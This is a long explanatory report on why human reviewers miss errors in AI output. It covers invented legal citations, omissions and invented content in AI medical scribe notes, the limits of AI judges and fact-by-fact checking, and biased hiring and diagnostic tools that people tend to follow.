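A busy supervisor may check a few citations and trust the rest. Suppose a model invents 3% of its citations, each independently of the others. A brief with 30 citations then contains at least one fake with probability

1 − 0.97³⁰ ≈ 60%

At GPT-4o's best rate in Liu and colleagues' test, 1.23%, the figure would be about 31%. At GPT-5.1's 6.57%, it would be about 87%.

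If exactly one of the 30 is fake and the supervisor checks five at random, the chance of finding it is one in six. For a 90% chance, the supervisor would have to check 27.

Invented citations probably tend to appear together, since a lawyer who checks nothing will leave them all in. The brief in *Shahid v. Esaam* had 15 citations, seven of them to invented cases. Checking five at random would have had a 98% chance of finding at least one. Spot checks therefore work well on a brief that nobody has verified, but they can easily miss the few invented citations left by a lawyer who verified nearly everything. That lawyer may also seem the most trustworthy.

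Reviewers have little reason to check only a sample of citations if they just want to confirm that the cited cases exist. Free Law Project offers software developers a service that checks every citation in a brief against more than 18 million known ones. A person still has to look into the citations the service can't find, and reading 30 decisions to see whether they support the argument could take days.

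### Two invented cases in a court order

In *Shahid v. Esaam*, invented cases got past both the lawyer who cited them and the judge who ruled on them. A woman in Georgia had asked the trial court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her before notifying her of the proceedings only through a published notice. The husband's lawyer filed a reply citing seven cases, none of which appears to exist. The trial court rejected the woman's request in an order that relied on two of them.

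The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted that order as well. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reports that the judge signed it in May 2024. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, notes that judges in many state courts commonly rely on lawyers to prepare orders. This saves time, but the judge then reviews a text written by one side, and may assume that the lawyer checked the citations and that the other side would have objected to any false ones.

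On appeal, the woman pointed out that the two cases did not exist. The husband's lawyer did not respond to this and instead filed the brief with seven invented cases and four real ones that had nothing to do with the points they were meant to support. The appeals court cancelled the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most its rules allowed. It made no finding on how the cases had entered the order and said it could only speculate about the use of AI.

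The two citations count as failures that escaped review because the court relied on them when it denied the woman's motion. The appeals court could undo that decision only because she appealed and someone on her side looked up the cases.

The same appeals court faced a similar problem a year later. *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (Berman, 2026) reports on the court's June 2026 decision about another trial court order that a lawyer had drafted. The court called the situation "regrettable".

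### What the case database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on content invented by AI. The database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026. By 23 November it held 2,334, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

Vaquill analysed the October version. Of its 1,492 American cases, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. Cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

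Most of the lawyers work alone or in small firms. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases involving lawyers, taken from an October 2025 copy of the database. Half of the firms were solo practices, and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. The AI tool was identified in only 34 of the cases. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of those and Westlaw's tools in six.

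Small practices make up much of the American legal profession, so they would dominate the list even if every lawyer were equally careful. Their lawyers also have fewer colleagues to check a draft, and some can't easily afford commercial databases. Lawyers who cite invented sources often tell the court that they had no time to check. Automation bias may also contribute.

Warnings don't always help. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who learned that he had cited a made-up precedent. He promised it wouldn't happen again, then cited more nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence.

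#### Why the count cannot give an escape rate

An error enters the database only if the lawyer misses it, an opponent or judge finds it, the judge writes about it and Charlotin learns of the decision. The database therefore omits errors that nobody caught, and it doesn't count the AI-assisted filings that contained no errors. Charlotin states that it does not track the wider universe of fake citations. Nobody can therefore use it to work out what share of errors escapes.

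The database probably also undercounts misdescribed sources, because they are harder to find. Charlotin's list includes 50 decisions dated 9 to 23 January 2026. Of these, 47 involve an invented item and 17 involve a misdescribed source. Sixteen of those 17 also involve an invented item.

There are two plausible explanations. Lawyers who don't check whether a case exists probably don't check what it says either, so the two errors would often occur together. Courts may also be unlikely to discover a misdescribed case unless an invented one has already made them suspicious. If so, many briefs containing only misdescribed cases pass unnoticed.

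One entry from that fortnight, *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, supports this. The court did not establish whether the brief contained invented material, but Charlotin ran his own automated checker on the brief and found at least two inventions and several misdescribed sources.

#### Is the problem shrinking?

The quarterly counts fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376. Robert reports that Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. Charlotin also thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

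The recent figures will probably grow, because decisions reach the database late. The database gained 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 of its cases dated from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions came from earlier quarters. A few dozen more late additions could erase much of the difference between the second and third quarters.

Even a real fall in the count could mean that errors have shifted to kinds that fewer people check for. If lawyers began checking that every case exists but not what it says, invented cases would disappear from court decisions while misdescribed ones stayed in the briefs. There are signs of this shift. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes a federal appeals court that observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. Hicks describes a test of AI-written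 briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or conceded points unnecessarily. A citation search would not expose a needless concession, and a lawyer would have to know the client's case well to recognize it as a mistake.

### Invented references in scientific papers

Invented references also get past the experts who review scientific papers before publication. Naito cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS and USENIX Security, two leading computer science conferences, contained at least two references that were probably invented.

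*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports a much larger audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. It estimates that 146,932 references were invented in 2025, a figure it calls conservative, and finds that journals' publication processes removed only a fraction of them. The invented references were spread thinly across many papers.

Peer reviewers could look up every reference, as lawyers could look up every case, but reviewers have less reason to. Their job is to judge whether the research is sound, and a paper, unlike a brief, usually has no opponent who gains by exposing a false source.

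Software could do much of this work. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined 69,557 academic references from ten AI models and found that the invented ones tended to list fewer authors than real ones. Only 16.5% of all the references were accurate, compared with 95.6% of those given by at least three models. Several models can still agree on a wrong reference, so an editor would do better to look each one up.

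A reviewer who only checked that each reference exists would miss real papers cited for findings they do not contain. Yin's count includes only references that do not exist, so it omits these errors. To find them, a reviewer would have to open each paper and compare it with the sentence that cites it.

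## Omissions and mismatches with the source record

An AI-drafted medical note can look normal even if it contains a false but ordinary sentence or omits something the patient mentioned. Unlike a lawyer, who can read the case a brief describes, the doctor reviewing the note often can't check it against its source, because the source is a conversation that has already ended.

The Davis physicians who graded drafts of their own notes reported both problems to Taylor and colleagues. One draft attributed a spouse's anxiety medication to the patient. Another had an instruction to draw blood in one week, when the doctor wanted it drawn one week before the next appointment. Sentences like these are common in medical notes, so a reviewer can tell they are wrong only by comparing them with what people said in the room.

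An omission is information in the source that the output should have included but didn't. One Davis draft left out a CT scan the doctor had discussed, and another left out the patient's account of weight loss and fatigue. The physicians placed both omissions in the two most serious categories of error.

If a patient mentions an allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic, and the AI's draft note omits it, someone reading the note later can't tell whether the patient has no allergies, the doctor never asked, or the software dropped the answer. A reviewer can question a wrong sentence, but to notice the missing allergy, the doctor has to think of allergies unprompted and then look for them in the note.

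Doctors' own reports can't show how often errors escape review, because doctors can report only the errors they notice. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of UK general practitioners, 44% of those using AI scribes said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. Among all the scribe users, 41% said they corrected nearly all of the documentation, and 16% said they corrected a tenth of it or less.

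### Four faulty drafts

In 2025 Biro and colleagues published an experiment that measured what doctors miss when they review AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 drafts and edited them as they saw fit. Four drafts contained errors. One misspelled a medication name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two lacked an urgent warning, one for a patient with signs of a possible blood clot and one for a child with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. The draft about the child offered only general advice on stomach viruses.

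In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed drafts that included four with errors. Each error was missed by at least 13 of them. On average, a physician missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four edited each draft but left the error in.

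Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that these physicians caught omissions and false statements at about the same rate, roughly a quarter to a third of each. This is weak evidence against the intuition that omissions are harder to catch. With two errors of each kind and 20 physicians, there were only 40 chances to catch each kind, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 15 percentage points.

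The omissions in this experiment were also ones that medical training helps a physician notice, whereas a doctor can't know from training that a patient mentioned a clindamycin allergy. The child's symptoms were in the message, so a physician who recognised them would know what the reply lacked. Even so, only five of the 20 physicians flagged the missing diagnosis.

Real drafts have similar gaps. In *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, Shryock reports that a Dartmouth study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors found that AI-drafted replies often skipped follow-up questions. A physician who approves such a reply may never get the answer that would have changed the advice.

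### Claims beside their own evidence

Reviewers can miss a mismatch even when the source is on the same page. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) asked 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a technology company to criticise a flawed data analysis without help from AI. The researchers classed eight of them as data science experts from their self-reports.

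The analysis examined which employees used an AI assistant and whether heavier users spent more time in meetings or on email. Participants corrected a written plan, then criticised a notebook, a document that combines code, results and commentary. The researchers had planted eight defects. Anyone could spot five of them by reading the text, but finding the other three required comparing a claim or a chart with the code or the numbers.

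| Planted defect | What would show it | Caught in either task (of 20) | Caught in the notebook (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who never used the assistant removed from the data | The text | 14 | 5 |
| Only one measure of use | The text | 12 | 8 |
| Employees grouped only by department | The text | 12 | 9 |
| Unsuitable type of chart | The text | 8 | 4 |
| Arbitrary cut-off treated as a finding | The text | 5 | 2 |
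| Chart axis that exaggerates tiny differences | The numbers | 3 | 3 |
| Code that doesn't do what the commentary describes | The code | 0 | 0 |
| Main result never stated | The numbers | 0 | 0 |

The totals exaggerate the difference between the two groups of defects. The first five appeared in both the plan and the notebook, so participants had two chances to catch them, while the last three appeared only in the notebook. In the notebook alone, the gap is smaller but still large: on average, 5.6 people caught each of the five defects in the text and one person caught each of the other three. Some participants may also have seen no reason to repeat a criticism they had already made of the plan, which would make the notebook figures for the first five too low.

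The last defect is both an omission and a mismatch. The notebook contained correlations of about −0.005, meaning that use of the assistant had essentially no relationship with meetings or email. The commentary explained what a high or a negative correlation would mean but never mentioned that these were close to zero. Nobody, including the eight experts, pointed this out, although the correlations and the commentary were in the same document.

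Participants had 30 minutes for both tasks, which may have left some with little time to check the code, and they didn't have to run it. But reviewers at work are often short of time too.

The same people had earlier used an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data didn't record who had left, so by default the agent constructed an artificial label from some of the data and then predicted that label from the same data. This circular procedure gives a meaningless accuracy above 90%. Of the 15 participants who produced a trained model, 11 submitted a circular one without noticing, including four experts. Two participants had asked their agents to check the work, but the checks didn't expose the problem.

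### An audit of three scribes

To find out how often AI-drafted notes depart from their source, someone has to read both. In August 2026, Fox, Markham and colleagues did this for three commercial scribes in *One note in three*. They ran the same 142 consultations through each product and obtained 565 notes. Most of the consultations were existing British and American recordings or transcripts, and the researchers wrote 40 themselves.

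An AI model searched the notes for errors and flagged 5,898 possible errors as important. Two AI models then tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. The 618 findings that survived appeared in 31.3% of the notes. Many involved missing or wrong information about allergies and medication.

Two of the three scribes also recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. In one call, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. The note still had a physical examination section that described the patient's rash. The doctor could easily catch this if they read that section. A colleague who opened the record six months later would see an ordinary examination and might rely on it.

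Some of the errors might not occur in a hospital. The scribes had no access to patient records, which would normally supply details such as the patient's name and the date. Excluding notes whose only failures were invented identities or dates lowers the rate to 24.8%.

#### How the instructions change the count

The researchers had the same AI model review 1,295 of the proposed errors again under different instructions. The model confirmed 9.3% when told strictly to reject an error whenever there was a defensible reason, and 79.0% under a lenient instruction. The share of notes in this sample with a confirmed failure ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the instruction.

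The headline figure of 31.3% is a strict count. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 confirmed findings without knowing which ones the AI panel had accepted, and a clinician with no part in the study upheld 12 of 12. Both also reviewed proposed errors that the panel had rated important but rejected, and considered all 13 genuine. The strict count therefore probably leaves out many real errors, though it is unclear how many of them matter to patients, since the panel rejected some as trivial.

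Fox and colleagues work for Composo, a company that evaluates AI systems, so they have a commercial interest in showing that AI output needs checking. The audit doesn't cover any of Composo's products, and they have published the findings, evidence and instructions so that others can repeat the audit.

Differences in method may also explain why omission figures vary between published audits. Omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in earlier audits, compared with 23.1% in this one. The results look much closer when measured as the share of notes with an omission, which was 15.4% in this audit and 18% in physicians' reports at Davis. A hospital comparing two vendors' error rates should ask what each vendor counted as an error and whether it counted individual errors or notes containing them.

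#### Doctors' own notes

Clinicians' own notes, an obvious standard for judging an AI's notes on the same visits, can differ from what was said. In their companion study, Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public research collections with the visit transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Missing facts were the most common kind, and some notes recorded a doctor's guess as a firm diagnosis.

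These counts probably also depend on the instructions, and a good doctor leaves some things out on purpose. But the counts make clinicians' notes a poor standard for grading AI scribes, since a scribe could be marked down for including something true that the clinician left out. An omission in an AI draft also doesn't show that the doctor would have written a more complete note alone.

### Why an AI judge misses what is missing

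A health system that produces thousands of notes a month can't pay people to reread every conversation. A cheaper option is an AI judge, a second model that reads the transcript and the note and reports problems. The companion study tested how well these judges work.

The researchers prepared notes that matched a checked list of facts from the transcript. They then made flawed copies, each with one fact removed or one piece of content added or altered. Eight versions of the judge gave the flawed copy the lower score in 79% to 94% of cases where content was added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% of cases where a fact was removed. Guessing would give 50%.

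In practice, a judge sees a single note with no correct copy to compare it with. Of the eight versions, the best one with an acceptable false-alarm rate flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, which is hardly better than chance. Two others flagged over 40% of the notes with an omission, but also about a third of the complete ones. Neither asking eight times and combining the answers nor rewording the instructions helped much.

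Added statements are easier to catch than omissions, probably because they give the judge something to look up. If the note contains a normal heart examination, the judge can search the transcript for one. The question "Is anything missing?" doesn't point to any particular text. In an earlier experiment outside medicine, models found omissions much more easily when researchers marked each gap, but a reviewer would have to find a gap before marking it.

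The eight judges came from one family of models and answered without extended reasoning, so newer systems may well do better. A judge from another family, given a single open question, flagged about 20% of the notes that had an omission and at most 3.6% of the complete notes. It was still much better at detecting added or altered content than omissions.

### Checking fact by fact

The remedy is to replace the open question with many narrow ones. The companion study's version has four steps.

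1. An AI model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists the clinically important facts. In one test it found about 39 per consultation.
2. A second pass removes duplicates and unsupported items, then grades each remaining fact by how much its loss would matter.
3. For each fact, a model answers a closed question, such as whether the note records the clindamycin allergy.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent, and names the fact.

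The model has to make the list before it reads the note, because otherwise it might list only what the note contains. A doctor should form a diagnosis before reading the AI's for the same reason.

The last step flags a note if any critical fact is missing. At the same rate of false alarms, this caught 20.6% of the notes with an omission, while flagging notes that contained a low share of the listed facts caught 7.6%. With 38 facts on the list, losing one lowers that share by less than three percentage points, even if the lost fact is a dangerous allergy. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%.

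The closed questions also matter more than the list. An ordinary judge that was given the list of facts but still asked for one overall score gained only about a third of the improvement. This suggests that a human reviewer with a checklist should answer each item separately instead of forming an overall impression, although the study didn't test people.

A cheaper version puts the whole procedure into one prompt and lets the model reason. The table compares both versions with the best ordinary judge, first on the prepared notes and then on 261 notes from the scribe audit.

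| Method | Prepared notes: omissions caught | Prepared notes: false alarms | Scribe notes: omissions caught | Scribe notes: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Fact by fact, separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Fact by fact, single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |
| Single prompt, stricter cut-off | – | – | 32.2% | 5.2% |

The gain is clear on the prepared notes, though even the better version misses nearly two thirds of the notes with an omission. It does better on critical omissions, catching 58.9%. The separate steps cost about $0.45 per note and the single prompt about $0.05, so checking all 7,545 Davis notes would have cost roughly $3,400 with the separate steps or $350 with the single prompt.

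The prepared notes may favour this method, because the researchers also used lists of facts to build them. A cruder checker with separately written prompts told complete notes from incomplete ones about as well, which partly answers that worry. But no outside clinicians have confirmed that a note should contain the removed facts.

The results on scribe notes were less encouraging. Real notes lack many facts, so both versions raised far more alarms. With a stricter cut-off, the single prompt caught 28 of the 87 notes with a known omission, and the ordinary judge caught 26. The single prompt's main advantage was fewer false alarms, with 9 against 17 among the 174 other notes. Some of those alarms may have been correct, since the strict panel had probably left real omissions unmarked in these notes. A hospital would need to set the cut-off using its own notes.

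#### What still gets through

Both versions miss most omissions when the missing fact appears elsewhere in the note. Suppose a doctor finds Murphy's sign, a painful response that suggests an inflamed gallbladder, and the draft mentions it in the assessment but leaves it out of the examination section. A model that searches the whole note for the fact will find it and report nothing wrong. Among 57 notes with this kind of omission, the separate steps flagged none and the single prompt flagged four. These omissions lose less information, and someone who reads the whole note can often still find the fact, but a colleague who reads only the examination section will not.

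Checking a note against a list of facts from the transcript also can't expose invented content. A note with a made-up examination can still contain every fact on the list, so it passes. To catch the invention, a reviewer or a second tool has to look up each of the note's statements in the transcript. The version with separate steps was much worse than ordinary judges at detecting added or altered content, although the single prompt was very good at it.

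The method depends on having a source. If a doctor notices something during an examination but doesn't say it aloud, it won't be in the transcript or on the list. If a clinic deletes the recording and transcript after sign-off, as NHS England allows, the check has to happen first.

### What clinicians did with the flags

Finding an omission helps the patient only if the reviewer then corrects the note. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that shows clinicians what a medical summary may have left out. The tool scores each sentence of the source for how important it is and how likely the summary is to omit it, then highlights those that score high on both. It also marks statements in the summary that the source may not support.

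Three clinicians each reviewed 25 documents. They had CARE's highlights in 37 of the 75 reviews and worked without them in the other 38. In all reviews, they could see the source and marked any important content missing from the summary.

The study's main result is that coverage of omissions rose from 50.4% to 79.0%. The 79.0% counts an omission as covered if either the clinician or CARE marked it, so it includes omissions that CARE highlighted but the clinician may have ignored.

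| | Without CARE | With CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by the clinician or by CARE | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Marked by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Marked by CARE | – | 56.7% |
| Marked by the clinician but not by CARE | – | 22.3% |

The clinicians' own catch rate rose by about 10 points, which was not statistically significant. The difference between 79.0% and 60.3% means that 18.7% of all omissions, a third of those CARE found, were highlighted on the screen but not marked by the clinician. Some clinicians may have agreed with a highlight and felt no need to mark the omission again, but the study didn't record whether they accepted each highlight.

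The highlights seem to have made little difference to the edited summaries. An AI model compared 70 of these summaries with their sources and found that editing had reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points, with or without CARE. If that is right, the tool displayed more omissions but did not reduce the number that remained in the final text.

False alarms may be part of the explanation, since a reviewer who finds that most highlights don't matter has good reason to start skipping them. CARE highlighted about 25 sentences per review, and only 17.7% of its highlights were true omissions according to the AI-generated answer key. The clinicians' own marks were no more precise, at 15.2%. Some of these false alarms were probably reasonable, because people disagree about what a summary should contain.

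The three clinicians in the study also differed widely. Without CARE, two found 70% and 63% of the omissions and the third found 20%. All three were co-authors who knew the study was about omissions, and reviews took about 11 minutes with or without the tool. Ordinary review is often much quicker, as in the orthopedic office mentioned earlier, so it may well catch fewer omissions than the 50.4% measured in the study.

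CARE lets users limit the share of omissions it leaves unhighlighted, but a stricter limit means more reading. The clinicians used an early version. To keep the average share below 15%, the current version highlights 29% of the sentences in conversations between doctors and patients. For hospital discharge summaries, it highlights about 236 of the source's roughly 360 sentences on average, which saves the reviewer only a third of the reading.

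## Bias that shows only across many decisions

A doctor who has the transcript can check a note against it, but a recruiter cannot tell from any single application whether a ranking tool is biased against women.

Suppose Anna and Peter both apply to manage a warehouse. Anna has led larger teams, and Peter knows the company's stock software. If the tool recommends Peter, his knowledge of the software is a good reason, and a recruiter who reads both files will see that only he has it. If the tool had recommended Anna, her experience would have been just as good a reason. The tool is biased if it tends to favour whichever strength the man has, but nobody can see that tendency from a single decision.

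An employer can look for this bias by comparing the shares of women and men that the tool recommends over many decisions. A tester can also check what the tool recommends when the same application carries a different name.

### How many candidates a comparison takes

Suppose a tool recommends 60% of qualified men and 50% of qualified women. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, an employer needs this many candidates in each group:

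n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80%. The second bracket reflects how much the two rates vary by chance. Finding a gap half as large would take about four times as many candidates, because the formula divides by the square of the gap.

Few recruiters see 770 candidates for one post. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) reports that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, view an average of 106 CVs per job. A recruiter who saw 53 men and 53 women would have only about an 18% chance of detecting the gap. The recruiter could reach 770 candidates by combining seven or eight posts, but would then need a record of every candidate's gender and result, including those the tool rejected.

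The four-fifths rule, a common US rule of thumb based on Equal Employment Opportunity Commission guidelines, treats a selection rate below 80% of the other group's as a warning sign. Here the ratio is 50/60, or 0.83, so the tool passes, even though it would recommend 100 fewer of every 1,000 qualified women than of every 1,000 qualified men.

The rule also doesn't account for sample size. Even if a tool recommended 55% of both groups in the long run, a recruiter with 53 candidates in each group would by chance find one group's rate below four fifths of the other's about one time in five.

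Even a large and reliable gap doesn't prove bias, since the men who applied may have had more relevant experience. The example avoids this problem by counting only qualified candidates. A real employer would have to decide who is qualified without using the tool's own scores.

### People who followed a biased tool

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct a tool that favours one racial group. Their 528 participants screened applicants for 16 occupations, eight well paid (such as nurse practitioner) and eight low paid (such as housekeeper). In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth clearly lacked the qualifications. All candidates had men's names.

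Anyone who rejected the unqualified candidate had to pick two people from one group and one from the other. Every sensible shortlist favoured one group, so no single shortlist was evidence of bias.

Participants did the first round without AI. In the other three, which came in random order, they saw simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The neutral AI recommended one White and one non-White candidate. Wilson and colleagues based the moderate bias on how often three real language models preferred White candidates in a screening simulation. The severely biased AI recommended only the two candidates from one group. The bias favoured White candidates for some participants and non-White candidates for others.

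| AI recommendations | White majority on the shortlist, well-paid jobs | White majority on the shortlist, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias towards non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Severe bias towards non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

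Participants chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates without AI or with neutral AI, with no significant differences between the two conditions. When the AI was moderately biased, their selection rates were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. They resisted severe bias a little, but still followed it about 90% of the time for well-paid jobs.

A low opinion of the AI only partly protected participants from its bias. Those who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by just 4% on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes, such as favouring White candidates for well-paid jobs, but by 49% when it contradicted those stereotypes. They may have recognised and discounted the familiar bias, but a tool can also have biases that nobody expects.

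The study also tested a possible remedy by having some participants first take an implicit-association test, which uses reaction times to measure how readily people link racial groups with high or low status. Employers already use such tests in training on unconscious bias. Taking the test first increased the selection of candidates who went against the stereotype, such as Black candidates for well-paid jobs, by up to about 13%, but the evidence for this is weak. The effect of task order varied significantly with the type of job, but none of the individual comparisons was significant, and participants' test scores did not predict their choices.

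### Do professional recruiters do better?

Wilson and colleagues recruited US residents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Many had a little hiring experience, which made no detectable difference to their choices. But nobody's job depended on the result, and professionals who have to work with the people they select might take more care.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan, and earned more if the applicants they chose performed well. One group had no AI, a second had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers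 told the professionals which AI they had and warned the third group that relying on its AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two AIs equally often, but the influence was small. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Yet this was enough to shift them from favouring women without AI to favouring men with the discriminatory AI.

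The direction of Wilson and colleagues' result probably carries over to professionals, but the size may not. The second experiment also gives a reason not to judge oversight by how often people overrule the tool. A recruiter who disagrees with the tool almost half the time looks independent, but its bias can still affect whom they hire.

Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs at Jobindex, where recruiters doing their normal work could review an AI's list of recommended candidates before searching for more themselves. For each stage, they divided women's selection rate by men's, so a ratio of 1 means parity.

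| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top recommendations | 0.70 |
| People recruiters contacted from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| Everyone contacted for jobs where recruiters reviewed the list | 0.85 |
| Everyone contacted for jobs where recruiters skipped the list | 0.81 |

Human review narrowed the gap but did not close it. Recruiters decided when to use the list, so the difference between 0.85 and 0.81 may partly reflect the jobs they used it for. The ratios also compare the selected candidates with everyone whose CV was available, including unqualified people. Still, when Kaya, who works at Jobindex, and Bogers compared candidates within each job category, men were over-represented among the people contacted in 74 of 87 categories.

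The recruiters couldn't see candidates' names, photos or gender. Jobindex had also stopped asking new users for their gender in 2021, to keep recruiters from taking it into account, so Kaya and Bogers had to infer many people's gender from their first names. An employer that stops collecting such data to prevent bias also makes bias harder to measure.

### Biased advice in diagnosis

Clinicians have a similar problem when a model relies on something irrelevant to the disease. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the US experiment mentioned earlier, which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. They showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart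 failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition.

Some of the AI models were deliberately biased. One predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. An 82-year-old who struggles to breathe may well have pneumonia, so the prediction looks reasonable for that patient. It would look suspicious only to someone who saw the same prediction for every patient in that age group.

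Half of the clinicians also received a heat map of the chest X-ray. The map should have exposed the bias in a single case because it highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the explanations to be obvious and expected clinicians to notice them.

Most clinicians apparently didn't notice the bias. Clinicians' accuracy was 73% without AI. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, and the difference between the two drops was not significant. Most of the loss without heat maps came from diagnosing diseases that patients didn't have.

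The experiment was an online survey, and the clinicians were younger than average. Each saw only a few biased predictions, so they had little chance to notice a pattern without the heat maps. Clinicians who work with a model for months might do better, if they see the relevant patients often enough to remember them.

Other research on heat maps is not much more encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. An AI prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, not a significant improvement. The study measured overall accuracy, not whether heat maps expose a biased model. Written explanations also had mixed effects in the dermatology and radiology experiments.

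### Submitting the same application twice

A paired test is a more reliable way to find this kind of bias. A tester submits two copies of an application that differ only in the name or another attribute. Economists developed the method by sending fictitious CVs to employers. It works better on software, because a person who receives the same CV twice may notice.

Researchers who study bias in people often have to show each person only one version of a case. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, 50 physicians were randomly assigned to watch a video of a patient with chest pain who was either a White man or a Black woman. Bias in such a trial can appear only as a difference between the two groups of physicians. A tester can, however, give both versions to the same AI model in separate sessions.

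A paired test of a hiring tool has four steps.

1. Collect realistic applications for the jobs the tool will screen.
2. Make a copy of each and change only the name, using several names for each group so that one unusual name doesn't decide the result.
3. Submit both copies separately, with the same job description, instructions and settings.
4. Count the pairs in which only one copy succeeded, and check which group the successful copies belong to.

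*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) ran this test on 14 language models, with 24,024 pairs each. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, advanced only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. In the other 94% of pairs, both candidates got the same answer. If names made no difference, the 1,396 split pairs should have divided about evenly. The gap in overall success rates was (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points.

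A paired test usually needs far fewer applications than a comparison of rates, because the two copies of each application have identical qualifications. For the earlier tool that recommends 60% of men and 50% of women, about 80 pairs give the same 80% chance of detection if 10% of candidates lose their recommendation when a man's name is changed to a woman's and none gain one. If 15% lose their recommendation and another 5% gain one, the tester needs about 155 pairs.

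The test requires no access to the model. The tester only has to submit many altered applications and see each result, which an employer can do if the vendor allows it. A recruiter who sees only a finished ranking can't run the test, and neither can a rejected applicant who sees only one decision. Courts can consider many such decisions together. Gao and colleagues note that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination based on race, sex and age.

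### What recent audits found

In Gao and colleagues' audit, every model from 2024 or later either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black-named candidates, by up to 3 percentage points. Most of these models also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. An employer therefore can't assume that an audit of an old model applies to its replacement, or that any bias will favour White or male candidates.

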